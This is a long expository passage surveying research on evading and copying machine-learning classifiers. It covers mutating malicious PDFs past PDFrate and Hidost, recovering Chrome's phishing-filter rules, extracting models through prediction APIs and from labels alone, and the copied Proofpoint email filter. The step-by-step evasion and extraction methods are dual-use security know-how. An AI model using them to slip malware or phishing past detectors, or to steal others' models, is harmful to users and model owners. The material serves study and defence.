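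The difference between feature lists and files can also protect a detector. Smutz and Stavrou had tested PDFrate by changing its most important features directly in the lists, which severely reduced its accuracy. Šrndić and Laskov got the same result with the top ten features. But the attack hardly worked on real files, because they could alter only five of the ten features and each alteration disturbed others. A test that never builds a file, like that of Biggio and colleagues, may therefore overstate the danger.

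### Mutating files until they pass

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoided the problem by altering the files themselves and never choosing feature values at all. Their method, genetic programming, imitates evolution:

1. Make 48 copies of a malicious file and randomly delete, insert or replace some of the objects in each, taking the new objects from legitimate files.
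2. Open every copy on an isolated virtual computer and check that it still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original.
3. Obtain the detector's score for each copy.
4. Stop if a working copy scores below the threshold. Otherwise discard the broken copies, keep the most promising ones and alter them again, for up to 20 rounds.

This attacker's adversarial cost depends only on whether the altered file still works, since a broken file is useless. The theory assumes that the attacker can calculate the cost of any input without effort, but here the attacker had to run the file to find out. These checks took more than 90% of the computing time.

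One target was a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 known features. The other was Hidost, which they had designed to resist evasion. Hidost records which of 6,087 paths through a file's tree of objects are present and classifies the result with a nonlinear SVM. In its designers' own test, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of malicious files Hidost missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

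Xu and colleagues found a working version of each of their 500 malicious files that evaded PDFrate, and did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. The computer could check about 1,000 versions an hour, which suggests roughly 250 queries per file for PDFrate and 80 for Hidost. The averages are low partly because the program first tried sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files. Inserting a single page got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate.

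The search took far fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's attacks with the full dictionary, but Xu and colleagues accepted any file that worked instead of looking for one close to the minimum cost. They could also see from the scores whether a change had helped, even when the detector still flagged the file. They acknowledge that hiding the scores or adding noise to them might make their search infeasible.

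Hiding PDFrate's scores would not have been enough to protect it. For 388 of the 500 files, the versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker with a copy of Hidost could have evaded PDFrate without querying it. The versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. To evade Hidost, the search had to change a file's structure, which also changed many of the counts PDFrate used. Adding pages and fonts changed those counts but had little effect on the paths Hidost examined.

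The results also show that earlier tests had restricted the attacker too much. Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions, as did Hidost's designers when they tested it. Of the 2,859 versions that evaded Hidost, 2,098 involved removing something and 761 used only additions, which Hidost was supposed to withstand.

The success rate of 100% applies to a selected group of files. Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 and excluded most of them because the malicious behavior did not appear on their virtual computers. An attacker who knows what the file is meant to do would not have this problem. Of the 1,384 files that remained, they also excluded those that either detector missed before any mutation. Hidost missed 882, so it was already far less reliable on these files than in its designers' test. The researchers ran both detectors on their own computer because they did not want to flood an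 online service with automatically generated malware, so there was no operator to notice the queries or retrain the detector.

### The phishing filter in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser, which over a billion people used in 2015, contained a classifier that checked web pages for phishing, such as imitations of a bank's login page. The classifier was on the user's own computer, and Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, recovered most of its rules by analyzing the software. Because they did not use queries to recover the rules, the study is not evidence of what an attacker can achieve with membership queries.

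The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules:

log-odds = w₁ + ∑ᵢ wᵢ · (product of the feature values in rule i), for i = 2 to 2,130

Each rule after the first combined one to four features, such as a phrase on the page or a part of its web address. Most features had the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a rule usually counted only when all its features were present. If the resulting probability was below 0.5, Chrome treated the page as legitimate. Otherwise it queried Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly. A phisher who got past the browser's filter also avoided that second check.

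Google had disguised the features with a hash function, which turns text into a code that is impractical to reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. Liang and colleagues read the weights from the browser's memory and then hashed large collections of words and web addresses. This revealed most of the 1,009 features, which let them recover 1,807 complete rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

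They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 passed. Adding a few features that counted in a page's favor was enough, on average between 2.2 and 3.7 depending on the kind of feature. For one imitation bank page, six added terms reduced the estimated probability of phishing from 0.9986 to 0.2784 (log-odds from about 6.6 to −1.0). These terms were good words in Lowd and Meek's sense, except that a web page can hide them from its visitors, so the phisher loses almost nothing by adding them.

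Removing suspicious features also got all 100 pages through, with at most five removals each. This took more care, because deleting a feature that belonged to several rules might also switch off a rule that favored the page. Liang and colleagues therefore recalculated the score for each possible removal, which they could do on their own computer as often as they liked, as Cutwail's customers could with SpamAssassin.

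### What each attacker could see

Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), classify attackers by whether they have perfect, limited or zero knowledge of the target. They add that "zero" is never quite accurate, because an attacker has to know roughly what kind of features a detector uses to make changes that affect its output. Xu and colleagues, for example, did not need a list of features, but they rearranged objects in the files because they knew that both detectors used structural features. The table compares the attacks by what the attacker saw of the target.

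| Attack | Seen by the attacker | Learned about the target | Copy of the model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, limited knowledge | labels for 100 files | an approximation of its scores | yes, a surrogate |
| Šrndić and Laskov | published features, sometimes the training files; scores only for finished files | an approximation, sometimes a poor one | yes, a surrogate |
| Xu and colleagues | a score for every altered file | which changes lowered the score | no |
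| Liang and colleagues | the program and its weights | 84.8% of the rules in full | yes, most of the real model |

The attack by Xu and colleagues is the closest to near-optimal evasion because it searches directly for an input that evades the detector. However, it depends on scores, which a membership query does not return. Biggio and colleagues used only labels, but they used them to train a surrogate rather than to guide the search. None of the four studies guided a search with yes/no answers from a remote detector, the situation Lowd and Meek described in 2005.

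## From evading a model to copying it, 2016

The attackers in the PDF and phishing studies wanted to get a file or web page past a detector, and they copied the detector only if that helped. In August 2016, Tramèr and colleagues presented attacks whose goal was to copy the model. They targeted machine learning as a service (MLaaS) platforms, which train a model on a customer's data and answer queries about new inputs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran such platforms. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, so a copy could reduce the income from the original model.

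### Agreement with the target

In 2005, Lowd and Meek had written that their attacker's goal was "not to perfectly model the classifier". For Tramèr and colleagues, near-perfect modeling was the goal, and they called it model extraction. Their attacker has no ideal instance and no adversarial cost, and wants only to make as few queries as possible. Success depends on how often the copy, f̂, gives the same answer as the target, f. They measured disagreement in two ways:

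R_test = share of a test set for which f̂(x) ≠ f(x)

R_unif = share of uniformly drawn inputs for which f̂(x) ≠ f(x)

The test set consisted of records they had kept out of the target's training data. For the uniform error, they drew inputs at random from the whole range of possible feature values and found that 10,000 were enough for a stable estimate.

A customer who wants free predictions about ordinary cases cares about the test error. The uniform error gives the same weight to cases that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience, as to ordinary ones. Neither error measures what an evader needs, which is agreement near the part of the boundary closest to one particular input. Both compare the copy with the target rather than with the truth, so a copy that corrects the target's mistakes has a higher error than one that repeats them.

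### Fees, training data and evasion

Tramèr and colleagues give three motives for copying a model. The first is to avoid fees. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. Anyone who wanted more predictions than the attack needed would save money by copying the model first. A platform that trained models cheaply and recovered its costs from later predictions would lose money, because the number of queries needed to copy a model does not depend on how much data it was trained on.

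The second motive is to learn about the training data. Other researchers had shown that an attacker can reconstruct a recognizable picture of a person by repeatedly querying a face-recognition model trained on that person's photographs. This took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for a model of 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues copied that model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

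"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016) lists evasion third among the reasons to copy a model. It cites Lowd and Meek, among others, for the point that someone who has learned how a spam or fraud detector decides can often evade it, but it does not test evasion with its own copies.

### Answers with confidence scores

Four of the five services they reviewed returned a confidence score with each label, usually the probability of each class. A logistic regression returns a probability p whose log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − T, so each answer gives a linear equation in the n weights and the threshold T, and n + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. A label alone shows only whether that sum is above zero, so the attacker needs many queries to get one equation, searching along a line for a point where the sum is almost exactly zero.

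In tests on models with two classes, solving the equations took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. At Google's minimum price, the largest of these attacks would have cost less than 10 cents. The attacker can choose all the queries at random and send them in one batch.

The same idea works for models with more than two classes and for small neural networks, but the equations are not linear, so the attacker has to solve them by numerical optimization. Copying a network with 20 hidden nodes (the units between input and output) took 5,410 queries on average for the copy to agree with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

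Decision trees need a different method, because their scores do not change smoothly. Every input that reaches the same leaf, or end point, of a tree gets the same score, so the score can identify the leaf. Suppose an input with size 50 reaches a certain leaf. The attacker varies the size between 0 and 100 and uses binary search to find that the score changes at 40 and at 60, which reveals two of the tree's tests. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to make an exact copy of a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves on BigML, using 1,150 queries. On Amazon, they copied four models for $0.03 to $0.15 each. They had trained all of these models in their own accounts.

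Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places made no difference to equation-solving attacks on multiclass models. Even with two or three places, these attacks did far better than attacks using labels alone. But rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees tested, because more leaves then had the same score. A platform could instead stop returning scores, which would leave the attacker with the membership queries that Lowd and Meek had studied.

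### Reusing the line searches of 2005

Tramèr and colleagues began their label-only tests with Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers with continuous features. Someone copying the model can stop once the line searches have measured the weights and the threshold, while an evader still has to choose a feature to change. But the copy has to include features that an evader can skip because their weights are too small to make them worth changing.

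They also describe an extension to SVMs with polynomial kernels, whose boundaries are curved. With two features and a quadratic kernel, the boundary has the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁² + a₄x₂² + a₅x₁x₂ = T

This is a curve in x₁ and x₂, but it is linear in the five quantities x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. An attacker who treats these as the features is attacking a linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call this extension straightforward, provided the attacker can convert inputs to the new features and back, but they report no results for it.

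The new features do not vary independently. A query that changes x₁² must also change x₁, so a line search cannot isolate the weight of either. The attacker can instead run line searches on the original features until they have five suitable boundary points, then solve for the ratios between the six unknowns, much as five points determine an ellipse. But the number of points needed grows quickly. With 100 original features there are 5,150 new ones, and the attacker needs a boundary point for each.

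The extension fails for the more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares two inputs by the distance between them:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

This function expands into a sum containing powers of the features of every degree, which gives infinitely many new features, so no finite number of line searches can measure all their weights. Tramèr and colleagues tried finite approximations, but training a copy on the target's answers worked better.

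### Training a copy on labels

They tested three ways of choosing the queries for this training:

- Uniform retraining draws all the inputs at random from the whole range of possible values.
- Line-search retraining queries the target repeatedly to find inputs close to its boundary, as Lowd and Meek's algorithm does, but then trains a copy on those inputs instead of calculating weights from them. It therefore does not require a linear target.
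- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. The attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, picks new inputs near the copy's own boundary, where it is least certain, and asks the target to label them. The attacker then retrains the copy and repeats.

With a budget of 1,000 queries and ten rounds, for example, adaptive retraining starts with 100 random inputs and adds 100 in each later round. The attacker owns the copy, so finding its boundary requires no queries to the target, whereas a line search uses several to reach one point on the target's boundary.

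For linear classifiers with two classes, they tried budgets from half a query to 100 queries per unknown (the n weights and the threshold). Both strategies that search for the boundary clearly beat uniform retraining. At fairly low budgets, adaptive retraining did best, beating even Lowd and Meek's algorithm, which measures the weights one at a time. If the queries run out halfway through that algorithm, the attacker knows nothing about the remaining features. Once the budget was large enough for a line search on every feature, Lowd and Meek's algorithm was clearly best. Those searches needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as solving equations from scores needs.

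The table gives the average number of queries for retraining with labels alone, and for attacks that use scores.

| Target | Best retraining strategy | Queries with labels only | Agreement | Queries with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | adaptive | 827 | over 99% | 41 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | adaptive | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 |
| Small neural networks | little difference | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data, 98.24% on uniform inputs | 5,410 (for over 99.9%) |
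| SVM with an RBF kernel | adaptive | 2,050 | over 99% | does not apply (no scores) |

Line-search retraining did no better than random queries on logistic regression with several classes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the searches are spread over several boundaries. Lowd and Meek's original algorithm does not work on these models. The copies agreed with the targets more often on test data than on uniform inputs, apparently because most real records are far from any boundary.

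Tramèr and colleagues report in their introduction that copies made using only labels agreed with the original models on more than 99% of the input space, but required up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. The factor of 100 comes from the models with several classes. For neural networks, agreement was slightly below 99% on uniform inputs, even with 100 queries per weight. At Google's minimum price, 108,200 queries would have cost about $54, and the researchers doubted that copying a network this way would be cheaper than paying for predictions. They thought it could still be worthwhile for someone with more at stake, such as an intruder trying to get past a detector. They did not test decision trees with labels alone.

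Adaptive retraining has another advantage over line searches. Many services accept a category such as "married" and convert it into yes/no features themselves, so the attacker cannot set those features to values in between. This makes Lowd and Meek's line searches impossible, but adaptive retraining copied linear models about as accurately as before.

Line-search retraining later did badly on much larger neural networks. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested it on networks that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs. They used the stronger version of the attack, which also receives the target's probabilities, but after about 100,000 queries its agreement score on real images was only 6.3% for digits and 0.2% for traffic signs. Against the digit network, it reached higher agreement on uniformly random images than the other attacks they compared. Such images look like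 static, and a copy can learn how a network classifies static without learning to recognize a digit.

### Debts to evasion research and to learning theory

Tramèr and colleagues credit Lowd and Meek with starting the research on evading classifiers through membership queries. They call the 2005 algorithm "the Lowd-Meek attack" and describe line-search retraining as a generalization of it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber call the same algorithm the earliest model-stealing attack in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), a study of copying models trained to resist evasion, also lists the algorithm as the first such attack.

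The line searches for continuous features in Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper carried over to model stealing. They are the only part of the paper that learns the classifier's boundary, though Lowd and Meek needed them just as a step towards evasion. The paper's search for yes/no features learns too little about the classifier to copy it, as do the searches that Nelson and colleagues designed to avoid learning the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues cite both groups mainly as evidence that copying a model is harder than evading it.

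The attack also drew on learning theory. Copying a model from its labels is the problem of learning with membership queries, which Valiant and Angluin had studied in the 1980s, except that the model's owner has not agreed to the copying. Tramèr and colleagues make this connection themselves and describe their work as a practical exploration of that theory. Lowd and Meek had also cited Valiant and Angluin, so the 2005 and 2016 papers resemble each other partly because both drew on learning theory.

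Adaptive retraining, the best of the three retraining strategies, came from active learning. In a 1994 paper that did not involve an attacker, Cohn and colleagues proposed querying only inputs in a "region of uncertainty", where rules that fit all the answers so far still give different results. They also warned against querying only where a single trained model is unsure, a shortcut that adaptive retraining resembles. In their example, the concept to be learned covered two separate areas, and the first random sample missed one. The network misclassified that area with confidence, so the area was never queried, even after ten more rounds. The random inputs in the first round of adaptive retraining reduce this risk but do not remove it.

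The attacks that needed the fewest queries drew least on the evasion work, because they relied on scores, which Lowd and Meek's attacker never sees. This may be why *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), which explains model extraction through the equation-solving attack, says that Tramèr and colleagues were the first to present the concept. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most papers on model stealing appeared from 2016 on, more than a decade after the 2005 algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm did not start the field by itself. By 2016, commercial services had models worth copying.

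The later attacks also replaced the algorithm where possible. An attacker who receives scores has no reason to use it, because solving equations takes fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues report that the algorithm needs at least 11 queries per weight, compared with one to four for solving equations, and consider this its main drawback.

### A copy made for evasion

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) still copied models in order to evade them. They trained a surrogate on labels from a remote target model, altered images until the surrogate misclassified them, and submitted those images to the target. Training began with 100 or 150 images of handwritten digits. In each round, they shifted every image slightly in a direction that changed the surrogate's output, had the target label the results, and retrained the surrogate. After 6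 rounds, the surrogate for a model on the MetaMind platform classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. When they started from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy was only 67.00%, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. With 800 queries to each, they got models on Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images, respectively.

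A copy that Tramèr and colleagues would have considered poor was therefore good enough for evasion, as Šrndić and Laskov had already found with PDFrate. Papernot and colleagues cite that study and the surrogate attack by Biggio and colleagues, but not Lowd and Meek or Nelson and colleagues.

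## Learning from labels alone since 2017

Since 2017 most researchers have worked on either copying models or evading them, and have moved from linear classifiers to neural networks. In the hardest version of both problems, each query still returns only a label.

### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model. In theft, the attacker wants to use an expensive model without paying to develop it. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants a copy to study before attacking the original, for example by evading it or finding out whose records were in its training data. The two motives call for different kinds of copy:

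- An accurate copy gives the right answer on typical inputs.
- A copy with high fidelity gives the same answer as the target on inputs of some chosen kind, including the target's mistakes.
- A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the target on every possible input.

Suppose a spam filter wrongly blocks every message that contains "invoice". A thief would be happy with a copy that lets such messages through, since it would be a better filter. A spammer planning an attack needs a copy that makes the same mistake and agrees with the filter on doctored messages as well as ordinary ones. *Dagger* (2026), on copying models that classify items in a network, still uses theft and attack as the two motives.

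Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, computed sets of copies that agreed with a target about equally well. Even when fidelity was high, these copies could differ widely in other ways, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people.

Making a functionally equivalent copy of a network can take an infeasible number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks whose output is zero except in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find by trial and error, as with Angluin's single string. If each feature can take p values, a layer of 3k neurons can make this search take on the order of pᵏ queries, even if the attacker sees the network's numerical outputs. In ordinary images p is 256, so nine neurons can require about 17 million queries, and 30 neurons about 10²⁴. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether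 two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who can read all their weights. Their proof uses subset sum, as did Lowd and Meek's proof about sign witnesses. An efficient attack therefore has to assume that the target is not one of these hard cases.

### Copying as active learning

Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a query strategy from active learning in 2016. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued more generally that active learning and model extraction are very similar, so a better method for inventing informative queries should also be a better method for copying models. Jagielski and colleagues list only two attacks that produce functionally equivalent copies from labels alone, Lowd and Meek's and Chandrasekaran and colleagues', and both work only on linear models.

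*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that if copying is active learning, the two should need similar numbers of queries. Yet papers on copying report successes with a thousand or two thousand queries on models that are much harder for active learning. Its explanation is that the attackers in these papers already had plenty of suitable data. An attacker with good data can train a decent model with little help from the target, as Biggio and colleagues had found with PDF files. The paper therefore recommends testing attackers who have little or no data of their own.

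Jagielski and colleagues doubted that an attacker who trains a copy on the target's answers could achieve very high fidelity. They cited a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples most standard training methods need grows exponentially with the number of layers. The alternative is to work out the weights directly, as Lowd and Meek did for linear classifiers.

### How bends in the boundary reveal weights

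The networks in these attacks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is above zero. Otherwise it outputs zero and is "off". This rule is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU):

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score.

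As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces, each of which is the boundary of a linear classifier with its own local weights. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use these bends to recover the network:

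1. Take two inputs with different labels and find a point on the boundary between them by binary search.
2. Measure the local weights there. Change one feature slightly, then use binary search to find how far another feature has to change to get back to the boundary. The ratio of the two changes gives the ratio of the two weights.
3. Move along the flat piece until the boundary turns away. This is a bend.
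4. Measure the local weights on the far side of the bend.

The second step is essentially Lowd and Meek's line search. It would complete the attack on a linear classifier, but on a network it only reveals information about one neuron. The two sets of local weights at a bend differ because the neuron contributes to the scores on only one side. Some combination of the two sets must therefore be proportional to the neuron's own weights.

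A single bend leaves many possible combinations, but a second bend from the same neuron usually leaves only one. In an invented example with three features, the local weights are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) at one bend, and (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, −1) at another. Apart from its scale and sign, only one list of weights can come from both pairs:

(2, 2, −1) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 3, −1) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, −1)

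With four or more features, bends from different neurons almost never share such a list, so the attacker can compare bends in pairs to find which belong to the same neuron. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input, treat them as the features, and recover the second layer the same way. Deeper layers take longer because many neurons in the previous layer are off at any given bend, and that bend gives no information about the weights on their outputs. Some neurons are on so rarely that the attacker may need millions of bends.

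An attacker does not need the scale of a neuron's weights, because the next layer can compensate for it, but does need their sign, because a neuron with weights (1, 2, −1) is on exactly where one with weights (−1, −2, 1) would be off. Carlini and colleagues determine the sign by moving away from the bend in both directions. On the side where the neuron is on, it passes changes to later layers, so a later neuron tends to switch after a shorter distance and cause another bend. The difference in distance is small and sometimes reversed, so they take a majority vote over 100 bends for an easy neuron and about 1,000 for a hard one.

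### The networks recovered so far

Yi Chen and colleagues had earlier published a label-only attack that took exponential time, and tested it on networks of at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers (the layers before the final one) and 935,370 parameters (weights and constants). The network sorted small color pictures into ten classes and was right 52% of the time.

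Their test confirmed each part of the method, but it relied on help that an outsider would not have. The researchers computed the local weights from the network itself instead of measuring them with queries. They did not count the weeks that matching the bends would have taken, and they assumed that they had recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. They later added a test that used only labels, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They built that network by hand, with weights at right angles to one another, which makes the signs much easier to find.

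*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by Ito, Miura and Todo, then showed that in trained networks the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grows exponentially with depth, not polynomially. A neuron that is always on never causes a bend, so the attack cannot find its weights, and without them it cannot continue to the deeper layers. Their solution is to recover the neuron's effect from bends in the next layer, which is possible because a neuron that is always on passes its sum along unchanged. The copy behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays on.

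The same researchers carried out the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the local weights already collected at the bends also contain evidence about the signs. A neuron's own weights are part of the local weights only on the side of the bend where the neuron is on, so the local weights on that side tend to align with them more strongly, in the same or the opposite direction. Checking this alignment takes no further queries. With 50 bends per neuron, the check gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits, compared with 337 for the older method given the same bends.

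Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a faster way to match bends. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method. They also attacked a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. This helps the attacker because bends from different patches all give information about the same weights.

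| Attack | Target | Recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | digits or clothing, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | all neurons except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | the same, six hidden layers | the same | 106 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | digits, four hidden layers of 64 neurons | weights without signs for two layers and part of a third | 21 million for the first layer, 1.8 billion for the second |
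| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | the convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |

Ito and colleagues' copies gave the same label as the original for 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. Almost all of their queries went to collecting the bends. Each bend took roughly 265,000 queries because the attacker has to measure 784 local weights on each side. The attack on the smaller network, which has 13,546 parameters, took about 390,000 queries per parameter, while Lowd and Meek's algorithm needs at least 11 per weight. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the attacks on the two networks would have cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, far more than it costs to train such small networks.

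These attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any numbers as inputs and that the target calculates with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 possible values for each color, would not allow such fine binary searches. Lowd and Meek's line searches failed on yes/no features for the same reason.

The attacks originally assumed that the attacker knew the number and size of the layers, but two papers from September 2026 remove that assumption for some networks. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, work out the layout of a convolutional network from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights. Their method needs only labels. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, work out the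 layout of networks without convolutional layers, but need the numerical outputs. They guess the size of a layer and increase the guess until the recovered weights show that it is right.

Defenses have only begun to appear. Kurian and Aysu described their "Train to Defend" as the first defense against this type of extraction. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* presented an attack that defeats it.

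### Following the boundary to a better image

An attacker who wants to evade an image classifier needs just one good point on its boundary. The ideal instance is the original image, and the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel an altered version that looks the same to a person. An image counts as flagged as long as the classifier labels it correctly.

In late 2017 Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels. It starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class, even one that looks nothing like the original. It then makes small random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, chooses its steps more carefully:

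1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Submit many slightly altered copies of that image. Average the changes, counting those that the classifier flags as negative. The result points roughly straight out of the flagged region.
3. Take a step in that direction and return to the first step.

The second step estimates the same local weights that Carlini and colleagues measure, but a rough estimate is enough because later steps can correct it. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), on recovering neural network parameters, still cites the evasion attack HopSkipJump alongside the label-only copying attacks.

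An example with two features shows how the search works and where it can get stuck. The original is at (0, 0), and the attacker wants the closest point that the classifier passes, measured by straight-line distance. The classifier passes everything with x₁ of 5 or more, and everything in a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 2). From the boundary point (5, 3), the attacker steps out to (6, 3) and searches back towards the original, reaching the boundary at (5, 2.5). Repeating this brings the attacker gradually closer to (5, 0), which is 5 from the original. No small step from there improves the result, so the attack stops without finding (0, 1.5), which is only 1.5 from the original.

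The point (5, 0) is a local optimum, better than everything near it but not necessarily the best overall. These attacks avoid the exponential lower bound for Euclidean costs by accepting a local optimum, because the bound applies only to an attacker who has to rule out much better inputs elsewhere. HopSkipJump does not rule them out, so it cannot guarantee how close its result is to the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

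### The cost of being flagged

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries should not all count equally, as theorists since 2005 had usually counted them. A query that the classifier flags may lead the operator to slow down or suspend the account, while one that passes looks like normal use. They found that existing label-only attacks make so many flagged queries that the attacks would probably fail against a real security system.

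Close to a flat boundary, a small random change is equally likely to put an input on either side, so the classifier flags about half of HopSkipJump's altered copies. With Nelson and colleagues' multi-line search, the classifier flags every query in the worst case.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries that pass. The title of the 2023 paper alludes to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, with only a few eggs to test. Suppose the boundary is in one of 1,000 intervals between an input that passes and one that the classifier flags. If the attacker is limited to two flagged queries, the best method is to start at the passing end and jump ahead by 45 intervals, then 44, then 43, and so on. After the first flagged query, the attacker returns to the last point that passed and moves forward one interval at a time.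 In the last column of the table, a query counts as 1 if it passes and 100 if the classifier flags it.

| Flagged queries allowed | Most queries needed | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,098 |
| 2 | 45 | 243 |
| 3 | 19 | 316 |
| no limit (binary search) | 10 | 1,000 |

Binary search uses the fewest queries but costs about four times as much as the search that allows two flagged queries. Allowing only one flagged query costs even more, because the attacker may have to make nearly a thousand unflagged queries.

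Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks along these lines and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new attacks needed moderately more queries in total, and others needed far more. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes the new attacks for ignoring the cost of queries that pass, because they can make millions of these for every hundred that the classifier flags. It proposes minimizing the total cost of both kinds, as in the last column of the table. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even the remaining few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

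### The copied Proofpoint filter

In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security copied a commercial email filter, Proofpoint Email Protection, and used the copy to evade the original. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, and the researchers trained their copy on these scores. They used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live system did not detect, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems. The catalog classes the attack as an exercise. The researchers presented it at the DerbyCon security conference, and their code is public under the name Proof Pudding, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

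Like Graham-Cumming in 2004, the researchers trained one filter on the results of another, but Proofpoint's headers gave them numerical scores, while he could tell only that a message had arrived.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020. Intruder's *CVE 2019 20634* rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating counts only a small loss of confidentiality, so it covers the leaked scores but not the malicious mail they could help deliver.

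Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title misprints the CVE number, offered customers ways to reduce the risk. It also noted that the scores came from MLX, a spam engine that customers commonly used with a second scoring service. A copy of MLX alone would therefore not reproduce all of the filter's decisions, but the researchers' copy was good enough to get mail past the live system.
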